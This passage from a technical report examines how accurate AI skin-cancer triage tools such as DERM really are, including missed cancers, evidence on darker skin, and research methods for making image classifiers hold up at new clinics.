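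The same point applies to a December 2026 test of ten consumer apps. *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that no app met both targets of flagging 90% of cancers and precancers and clearing 80% of benign lesions. But every lesion had been biopsied, and DERM would also fall far short of the 80% target on such lesions. The missed cancers are more serious. The worst app flagged about 42% of the cancers and precancers, and one missed all 20 melanomas, even though trained clinic staff had taken the photographs.

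### Cancers that nobody looks for

Sensitivity can be measured only on cancers that somebody finds:

measured sensitivity = cancers flagged / (cancers flagged + missed cancers found later)

Suppose 60 of 1,000 lesions are cancers. A classifier flags 54 of them and calls 6 benign. A doctor who checks the benign results catches 2 of the 6, and the other 4 are never biopsied. The true sensitivity is 54 of 60, or 90%, but the measured sensitivity is 54 of the 56 known cancers, or 96%. If the records list the 4 undetected cancers as benign, they also count as correct answers and raise the measured specificity.

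At the hospital in north-west England, remote dermatologists checked DERM's proposed discharges. This review and the appointments that followed found four cancers that DERM had classified as benign. DERM had classified three more cancers as actinic keratosis, a precancer. With these seven misses, it detected 141 of 148 cancers, a sensitivity of 95.3%. But the remote dermatologists also discharged 231 lesions. If five of those (about 2%) were cancers that DERM had classified as benign, its sensitivity would be 92%.

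Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary with the same title as Thomas and colleagues' paper, raised a related objection. When version B replaced version A, the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software can't halve the number of cancers among the people referred, so Anderson and colleagues suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the data were analysed.

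The missing outcomes make the sensitivity estimate less certain, but not necessarily too high. Patients on a biopsy list have already been referred, often because DERM flagged the lesion, so adding the missing cancers could raise both the number detected and the total. The estimate would be too high if cancers that DERM missed took longer to confirm, as they may have because they needed an extra review. In a *Response*, Thomas's team conceded that the criticism about missing outcomes was partly correct but denied that it substantially undermined the results.

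Missing outcomes remain common in larger datasets. McLauchlan and colleagues had a final diagnosis for 77.5% of 116,419 lesions. The other 26,000 or so would matter little if they resembled the rest, but a few hundred missed cancers among them would noticeably lower the sensitivity. Skin Analytics also advertises that DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. That figure is the share of its benign results that are correct, which would be high even for a poor classifier where cancer is rare.

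### Errors that doctors share with DERM

A second reader protects patients only against errors that the reader doesn't also make. NICE cites an estimate that a doctor's review would raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. The reviewers would then catch three of every five cancers that DERM missed. In another study that NICE cites, doctors working from images had a sensitivity of 97%. If their errors had nothing to do with DERM's, review would raise the total to

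0.95 + 0.05 × 0.97 = 99.85%

The lower estimate suggests that the cancers DERM misses are unusually hard for doctors to detect too, or that a benign result from DERM makes reviewers less suspicious. The figures come from different studies, so how often both miss the same cancer is uncertain. These cancers are also the least likely to be counted, because neither DERM nor the reviewer refers the patient for a biopsy.

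The review finds few cancers for the number of discharges it stops. In the government-commissioned evaluation, reviewers overturned 754 of DERM's proposed discharges and found seven cancers among them, mostly low-risk ones. The evaluators found no patients who returned within six months with a cancer after the reviewers had discharged them, but six months is short for a slow-growing cancer, and a patient might return to a different hospital.

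Some hospitals now discharge patients without this review. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on 8,391 patients at two hospitals where software discharged low-risk cases on its own. The software recommended discharge for 37% of patients at one hospital and 32% at the other. False negatives were rare, and the researchers found no adverse outcomes in the follow-up available. But earlier studies discovered missed cancers mainly through the reviewer, so without one, the number of known misses could fall even if the software missed just as many.

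In June, Skin Analytics (2026) announced European certification for DERM Zero, which works on ordinary smartphone pictures taken without a dermoscope. The patient numbers in the announcement come from DERM, which hospitals have used for years with a dermoscope. DeepDerm's results in the MIDAS study showed that accuracy on one kind of picture may not hold for the other.

### DERM on darker skin

The 2023 study included 94 lesions with a final diagnosis on skin types V and VI. Only one was an invasive cancer, a basal cell carcinoma, and DERM referred it correctly. One case says almost nothing about sensitivity. If a device detects every cancer in a test, the test needs about 59 cancers to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 95%, because

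0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

There is more evidence on false alarms, and it is less favourable. DERM labelled 39 of the 88 benign lesions on these skin types as benign, or 44%. Version B assessed about two thirds of the 94 lesions, and it correctly labelled more than 70% of benign lesions overall. Given the mix of versions and sites, the expected figure is about 65%. Chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall this large, although the benign lesions on dark skin may have been of different kinds. Thomas and colleagues report the 44% without making this comparison.

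Other evaluations found no difference in sensitivity. NIHR ARC KSS reports similar results across skin types but calls the analysis exploratory. Company data that NICE reviewed included no missed cancers on skin types V and VI. However, people with black or brown skin account for only about 3% of the data in NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024). NICE therefore recommends that a health professional review every case in this group. It reviewed its recommendations in March 2026 and left them unchanged.

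Southampton Clinical Trials Unit is preparing a larger independent study, *REAL-DERM*, which will compare NHS services that use DERM with others that don't and examine accuracy by skin tone. University and NHS researchers will analyse the records of at least 200,000 adults, half of them from services using DERM. Even this study may be too small to measure DERM's sensitivity in Black and Asian patients precisely. According to NICE, about 6% of urgent referrals are cancer, and people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK. At those rates, the 100,000 patients from services using DERM would include about 6,000 cancers, at most about 30 of them in Black and Asian patients. If DERM detected all 30, the study could show that its sensitivity in this group was above about 90%, but not that it was above 95%.

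## Experiments on remedies

The most direct way to improve a classifier's poor results at a new clinic is to train it further on labelled images from that clinic. A few hundred such images closed DeepDerm's skin-tone gap on Stanford's lesions, and Google's classifier gained 12 points on clinicians' photographs when its developers retrained its final layer on Stanford cases. But a company that sells a classifier to fifty clinics seldom has labelled images from each, and a phone app has no single clinic to adapt to. Researchers have therefore looked for remedies that need less information. Some require only a guess about what will differ in the new setting, while others need either unlabelled images from the new source or labels for the misleading cues.

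### Training on altered copies

Augmentation randomly alters each training image, for instance by rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours, and keeps the label. A network that relies on a property that keeps changing will make more training errors, so gradient descent pushes it towards other cues. The method depends on altering the right property. On MNIST-C, fine-tuning on moved digits nearly eliminated a CNN's errors on them, while fine-tuning on the other alterations helped much less.

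Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, addressed artefacts in skin images. They combined hand-made labels for about 4,000 dermoscopic images and found black frames (dark corners or edges) in 26% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. They weakened the link between frames and cancer by pasting more frames at random onto training images of both classes, rather than trying to erase the existing ones.

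To test the result, they pasted frames that they had not used in training onto every test image and counted how many of the network's answers changed. They also measured the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged lesions that are malignant:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The table compares ordinary training with training in which each image had a 50% chance of receiving a frame. ViT is a transformer, and the other two networks are CNNs.

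| Network | Training | Answers changed by a frame | F1, original images | F1, framed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 25.6% | 88.2% | 51.9% |
| DenseNet | Frames added | 0.7% | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| EfficientNet | Ordinary | 6.7% | 86.6% | 73.8% |
| EfficientNet | Frames added | 4.1% | 79.1% | 73.2% |
| ViT | Ordinary | 66.6% | 88.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT | Frames added | 2.1% | 90.2% | 86.9% |

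The remedy worked very well for DenseNet and ViT. EfficientNet's answers changed less often, but its F1 score fell by 7.5 points on the original images and did not improve on the framed ones. Counting changed answers is therefore not enough to judge a remedy, since a classifier that called every lesion benign would never change its answer.

Adding a ruler had a much smaller effect. After ordinary training, it changed about 2% of the answers, mostly from malignant to benign. The scale bars that Winkler and colleagues added shifted a commercial classifier's answers the other way, toward malignant, so the direction of the error probably depends on the training images.

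Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues did not test the networks on images from an external source. Their results show that a network can learn to ignore frames, but not that it would then diagnose lesions better at another clinic.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Augmentation requires developers to know which property to vary. Invariant risk minimisation instead looks for cues that have the same relation to the label in several training sources. It treats a network as two parts, Φ, which turns an image into features, and w, which turns the features into scores. If R_e is the average loss on source e, the objective is

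minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over all training sources

subject to: w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) for every source e

The notation w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The condition excludes cues whose reliability differs between sources. In Coloured MNIST, a classifier that follows colour should be 80% confident in the first training set and 90% in the second, so no single w is best for both. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in each set, so it meets the condition.

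Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a second training problem at every step, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

minimise the sum over sources of [R_e(Φ) + β × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

Here Φ produces the final score, w is a single number that multiplies it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero only if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss on that source.

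Suppose a network follows colour with 85% confidence, the average for the two sets. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, so the squared slopes add up to 0.015. Before the penalty is added, the network's total loss is 0.85, compared with 1.12 for a network that follows shape with 75% confidence and has no penalty. The method therefore favours the shape network over this colour network only if the penalty weight β is above about 19.

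In the original experiment, a network trained with the penalty classified 70.8% of the training images and 66.9% of the test images correctly. On the test images, ordinary training reached 17.1%, and a network given greyscale digits reached 73.0%. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that the approach finds the stable relation in certain linear models if there are enough sources and they differ enough. They could not extend the proof to nonlinear networks, and the number of sources it requires grows with the size of the model.

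### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Another objective concentrates on whichever group of training images has the highest loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) chooses the network that achieves

the smallest possible value of: the largest average loss in any group

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form the groups by combining the label with a suspected shortcut. For surgical ink, the four groups would be melanomas and moles, each with and without ink. A network that treated ink as a sign of melanoma would do badly on inked moles, so training would concentrate on them even if they were rare.

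The choice of groups can determine which rule group DRO selects. If the groups are the two training sets of Coloured MNIST, it selects a colour rule over a shape rule, because the colour rule has an error of 20% in its worse group and the shape rule 25%. If the groups combine label and colour, it selects the shape rule, which is wrong on about 25% of the images in each group, because the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of the four groups. However, developers must already know that colour is the shortcut to form these groups.

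Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. The researchers also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond men were rare. The task was to recognise blond hair. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-50.

| Dataset and length of training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
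|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, full | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

After full training, both methods fitted nearly every training image, including those in the rare groups, so the largest group loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing to correct. Stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights prevented the networks from memorising the rare images. With either change, group DRO achieved far higher accuracy in the worst group than ordinary training ever did, but its average accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than that of full ordinary training.

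In this experiment, the worse group clearly improved. But the test groups were the same as the training groups, so the experiment covers a change in their proportions, not a new camera or disease. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto et al., 2022) adapted the method to melanoma by grouping training images by the artefacts they contained, such as rulers, dark corners or both.

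### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that many reported gains came from comparisons with poorly tuned ordinary training. They built DomainBed, a shared test of nine training methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers tested on each source in turn after training on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

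The table gives average accuracy under two ways of choosing settings such as β. The first picks the settings that work best on held-out images from the training sources. The second uses labelled images from the test source, which a developer would not have in practice. The methods DANN and CORAL make features from different sources resemble one another.

| Method | Coloured MNIST, chosen on training sources | Coloured MNIST, chosen on test source | All seven datasets, chosen on training sources | All seven datasets, chosen on test source |
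|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| DANN | 51.5% | 58.3% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Invariant risk minimisation kept its advantage on Coloured MNIST only when they chose settings using images from the test source. Using images from the training sources favours settings that let the network rely on colour, because colour predicts the label in those images. Even when the researchers used the test source, the method's small overall lead came entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, it averaged 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training.

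The Coloured MNIST figures are lower than the original figures partly because they average three tests, each leaving out a different set. A network that scored 73% on two of the sets by using shape and 10% on the third by using colour would average 52%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong performance of ordinary training to larger networks, augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might benefit from similar improvements. DomainBed contains no images of skin lesions, and its only handwritten digits are artificially coloured or rotated. In its tests of group DRO, each group was a whole source rather than a combination of label and shortcut, so its findings do not contradict the Waterbirds result.

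Later work has not overturned the finding. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes similar results on another benchmark, WILDS, and in federated learning, where institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports a new method that ranks first or second on DomainBed's real images but shows no significant gain on the two digit datasets. The method's settings were chosen using labelled images from the test source, so a developer without such images might not get the same benefit.

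For PACS, the dataset with cartoons and sketches, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints accuracies of 85.5% for ordinary training, 83.5% for invariant risk minimisation and 84.4% for group DRO. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives the DomainBed finding as its reason for a similar comparison of methods that combine several kinds of data.

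### Removing information about artefacts

Developers who know which artefacts mislead a network can try to remove information about them from its features. The usual method attaches a second classifier to the features and trains it to detect the artefact, such as a ruler. The method reverses the adjustment that this training would normally make to the features, so that rulers become harder to detect, while the main classifier learns the diagnosis from the same features. If this succeeds, the features still separate melanomas from moles but no longer contain information about whether a ruler is present.

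Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, tried this on seven artefacts at once: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. They labelled the artefacts by hand in the ISIC and Atlas images from the earlier black-box experiment. No single artefact was strongly linked to the diagnosis, so they built "trap sets" by choosing training images in which artefacts predicted the diagnosis well and test images in which the relation was reversed.

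They also tried replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. The table shows AUROC for ResNet-18.

| Method | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic images | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| Artefact information removed | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

On the trap test, removing artefact information only raised the network's performance to the level of guessing. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that such methods are not ready to solve the problem. The gain of 0.038 on dermoscopic images from the Atlas, an external source, is more encouraging, but the gain of 0.024 on its ordinary photographs is no larger than the variation between data splits. Replacing the background helped most on the trap test but slightly reduced performance on the Atlas, perhaps because the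 surrounding skin contains useful information.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, suspected that removing seven artefacts at once had made the tasks interfere with each other, so they removed one at a time and compared several techniques. One technique, Turning a Blind Eye (TABE), pushes the second classifier towards giving every answer the same probability.

For the artefact tests, the researchers deliberately created a shortcut by deleting benign training images with ink and adding many altered copies of inked melanomas. They then tested the network on the 130 lesions that Winkler and colleagues had photographed with and without ink. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.990 without ink and 0.902 with it. The best removal method raised the AUROC with ink to 0.957, recovering about 60% of the loss. In a similar experiment with rulers, AUROC fell from 0.999 to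 0.831, and the best method raised it to 0.958.

These lesions came from a source that supplied no training images, so the improvement carried over to new patients. But the researchers had made the shortcut unusually strong and knew exactly what it was, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would improve a classifier trained on an ordinary mixture of images.

### Removing information about the camera

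A second experiment more closely resembled using a classifier at a new clinic. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used the original ISIC images and tried to remove information about the device that took them. The archive did not supply the device names, so they used each image's dimensions as a substitute. They trained five networks on dermoscopic images and tested them on external collections, including Asan, a set of 852 ordinary photographs. The table shows AUROC before and after adding TABE.

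| Network | Atlas, dermoscopic images | Atlas, ordinary photographs | Asan, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.757 → 0.811 | 0.565 → 0.629 | 0.477 → 0.685 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.802 → 0.746 | 0.606 → 0.541 | 0.704 → 0.617 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.819 → 0.817 | 0.616 → 0.674 | 0.768 → 0.857 |
| DenseNet | 0.775 → 0.809 | 0.559 → 0.622 | 0.655 → 0.743 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.762 → 0.751 | 0.528 → 0.593 | 0.671 → 0.735 |

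Across the five networks, AUROC rose by an average of 0.072 on Asan and 0.037 on the Atlas photographs, but by only 0.004 on the Atlas's dermoscopic images. So the benefit was largest where the test images differed most from the training images, though ResNet-101 got worse on all three collections. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei focus on ResNeXt-101, which had the best scores on most of the test sets, but a developer would need labelled test images to choose a network that way.

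Image dimensions may also reveal the clinic. Removing this information could stop a network from using the clinic as a shortcut, but it could also discard real signs of disease that are more common at one clinic.

### Reducing skin-tone gaps

The same technique can remove information about skin tone. *LesionTABE* (Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu, 2026) combined TABE with LesionCLIP, a model trained on 438,000 pairs of ISIC images and written descriptions. The researchers trained on Fitzpatrick17k and tested on two external sources, PAD-UFES-20 for cancer and SCIN for telling eczema from psoriasis.

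Their main measure for cancer detection is the lowest sensitivity of any skin-tone group divided by the highest. They calculate this ratio for each diagnosis and average the results, so 1 means equal sensitivity across groups. On PAD-UFES-20, the ratio was 0.42 for a standard network pretrained on general photographs, 0.47 with LesionCLIP alone and 0.56 with LesionCLIP and TABE. Balanced accuracy rose from about 68% to 71.8%.

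The ratio can rise even if the worse group doesn't improve. For example, if sensitivity is 60% in one group and 80% in another, the ratio is 0.75, and reducing the better group's sensitivity to 65% raises it to 0.92. The rise in balanced accuracy makes this less likely, but it is weak evidence about dark skin because only 9 of the 1,212 PAD-UFES-20 images show skin types V and VI. Six of the nine are malignant, so classifying one more malignant image correctly raises sensitivity in that group by 17 points.

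SCIN has more dark-skinned patients, but only 56 of its images in this test show psoriasis. The corresponding ratio for balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.80; LesionCLIP alone reached 0.71. Mexia Diaz and colleagues report ratios instead of results for each group, so it is unclear how much the worst-served patients gained.

*Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* describes another approach, which gives images with unusual skin tones more weight in training. For each image, the researchers measure how far its distribution of skin colours is from the typical one. They then estimate how common that distance is among the training images and set

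weight = 1 − (density − lowest density) / (highest density − lowest density)

Images at the most common distance get a weight of 0, so they do not affect training, and those at the rarest distance get a weight of 1. The method can give extra weight to both unusually light and unusually dark skin, because both are far from typical.

The researchers tested the method only on HAM10000. Their smallest group, skin type VI, had four test images. ResNet-50 classified one of them correctly after ordinary training and two or three after reweighting, depending on how the researchers measured distance. Its accuracy on type I fell slightly in most of these tests, for example from 83.7% to 82.8%. An older method, which weights whole skin-type groups, raised the number of type VI images ResNet-50 classified correctly from one to three but lowered another network's from two to one. The skin types came from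 pixel-based estimates, which agree poorly with colorimeter readings.

### Adapting to unlabelled images

A new clinic or post office can often supply plenty of images without labels. Unsupervised adaptation uses these together with labelled images from the original source. One common method, adversarial feature matching, works as follows for a network trained on MNIST and intended for USPS:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled MNIST digits and unlabelled USPS digits, and the network turns each image into features.
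2. A digit classifier predicts the MNIST digits from their features, and the program calculates its loss from their labels.
3. A source classifier predicts whether each image came from MNIST or USPS. This requires no digit labels.
4. The program adjusts both classifiers to reduce their own losses.
5. It adjusts the features to reduce the digit classifier's loss but increase the source classifier's loss, using the same reversal as in artefact removal.
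6. It repeats these steps until the source classifier can hardly tell the collections apart, and then uses the digit classifier on USPS.

The method is meant to reduce the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, but checking the theorem's last term, λ, requires labels from the new source. The method could match the features of USPS 7s to those of MNIST 1s, which would make the collections look alike but make the classifier worse.

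Label shift causes a more predictable error. Suppose zeros make up 10% of the training digits and 20% of the digits on New England mail. If the features match perfectly, the classifier must predict "0" at the same rate for both. A classifier that labels all the training digits correctly predicts "0" for 10% of them, so it misses at least half of the zeros on the mail. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly object that matching can force features to look alike even when the real causes of the label differ between sources.

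DomainBed tested DANN, a form of this method, on MNIST digits rotated by six different angles. Average accuracy on the angle left out of training was 98.0% with ordinary training and 97.9% with DANN. This is a limited test of adaptation because DANN matched features only among the five training angles and received no images from the sixth. Ordinary training was also already so accurate that there was little room for improvement.

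How much adaptation can improve accuracy depends heavily on the starting accuracy. Judging by Seewald's results, even very successful adaptation might add less than half a percentage point for a CNN trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, but about 22 points for one trained on USPS and tested on DIGITS.

Poor preprocessing and small training sets can make adaptation look more useful than it is. An experiment that skipped a step like Seewald's brightness correction, or used only 2,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits, would probably start from a lower accuracy, and some of the gain attributed to adaptation could be available by simpler means. Suppose adaptation raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, but with better preprocessing it raises accuracy from 96% to 97%. The gain from adaptation falls from 10 points to 1, although the final classifier is better.

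Evidence from other tasks also suggests that large gains are unlikely. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2022 evaluation on ten datasets in which adding unlabelled images often gave no improvement over well-tuned ordinary training.

### Broader pretraining

Pretraining on a larger and more varied collection of images needs no information about a particular clinic. It might help because the network learns features that still work on unfamiliar images, or because the collection contains images like those at the new clinic. In the second case, the benefit may disappear if the clinic uses a camera or sees a disease that the collection lacks.

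The LesionTABE experiments offer some evidence for the first explanation. Replacing a network pretrained on general photographs with LesionCLIP improved the external skin-tone ratios even without TABE, although the internal ratios fell. LesionCLIP's pretraining images came from ISIC, which consists mainly of dermoscopic images of light skin, while both external tests used ordinary photographs, so close copies of the test images are unlikely to explain the improvement. But the two networks also differed in design, and a ratio between groups does not directly measure accuracy.

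*Picking the Right Image to Classify* (Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that broad pretraining leaves much of the problem unsolved. The researchers compared nine pretrained networks, including PanDerm, MONET and several trained on general photographs. None had trained on the study's six dermatology datasets. The researchers kept the networks fixed and trained simple classifiers on their features.

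Two photographs of the same case received different diagnoses 50% of the time on average, ranging from 34% to 69% across datasets. In some datasets, the photographs showed different parts of the body, so camera angle and lighting do not explain all the disagreement. Still, a classifier should ideally give the same diagnosis for every photograph of a patient with one condition.

Kunwor and colleagues' results suggest that the content of the pretraining images matters too, since networks trained on varied skin images did better on SCIN than one trained on general photographs. To separate the two explanations, researchers could retrain the network without the pretraining images most similar to the test images, and compare it with one retrained without the same number of randomly chosen images. If only the first did much worse than the original network, similarity to the test images would explain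 most of the benefit.

### Refusing or replacing unreliable images

Instead of improving every answer, a program can refuse to classify images it is likely to get wrong. One approach rejects an image if the highest predicted probability is too low. Another rejects it if its features are unusual compared with those of the training images. A common measure for this is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √[(z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)]

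Here z is the list of features for the new image, m is the average of those features for a class, and S describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3.

Gröger and colleagues argue that such detectors miss many photographs that cause errors. A photograph taken from an unfamiliar angle is still an ordinary photograph of skin, so its features may look typical even when the classifier gets it wrong. Their study starts from this premise and did not test detectors that refuse images. It tested a related task, choosing which of several photographs of a case to classify.

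Each classifier was trained on one type of photograph and tested on all the photographs of new cases. The performance measure is the weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the diagnoses, weighting each by how common the diagnosis is. The table shows the gain in percentage points over choosing a photograph at random. "Perfect choice" means picking a correctly classified photograph whenever the case has one.

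| Dataset | Most confident photograph | Confidence and Mahalanobis distance | Average over all photographs | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASSION, sub-Saharan Africa | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 19.8 |
| DermaCon-IN, India | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| SCIN | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 18.7 |
| derm7pt | 4.5 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 21.7 |
| HAM10000 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 14.5 |
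| Mean | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 19.6 |

The best method for selecting a photograph recovered less than a quarter of the possible gain on average. Averaging the predicted probabilities over all the photographs worked just as well and did not require choosing one. In cases with both correctly and incorrectly classified photographs, the classifier's confidence separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.70. The overall size of the feature values, which some methods use to detect unusual images, did no better than chance. This supports the premise that such detectors can miss photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

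The 20-point gain from perfect choice probably overstates what any real method could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a classifier has a 50% chance of being right on each of three photographs, and its errors are independent. At least one answer will be right in 87.5% of cases, so perfect choice would add 37.5 points. But if no photograph is more informative than the others, no method could identify the right answer without knowing the diagnosis.

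Choosing among photographs also cannot help when the classifier gets all of them wrong, as it did in 59% of SCIN cases. A program could then ask for another picture or refer the patient to a doctor, but only if it detected the problem. Checks made while taking the picture, like those in the DermAI app, partly avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on the classifier's confidence. But they cannot detect a disease that was missing from the training data.
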